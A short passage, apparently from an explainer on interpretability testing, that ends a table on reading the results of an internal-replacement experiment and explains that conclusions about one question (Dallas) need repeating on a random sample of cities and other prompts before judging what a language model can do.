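| The same, but the internal replacement has no effect | Undecided: the model may use direct links, the replacement may have missed the right place, or other parts may have compensated |

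These conclusions apply to only one question. To say what the model does in general, the tester would have to repeat the protocol on a random sample of cities, most of them much less famous than Dallas, and report how often each pattern occurred. If the model kept failing, the tester would have to try other prompts, let it write out its steps and perhaps train it further before concluding that it couldn't combine the facts.
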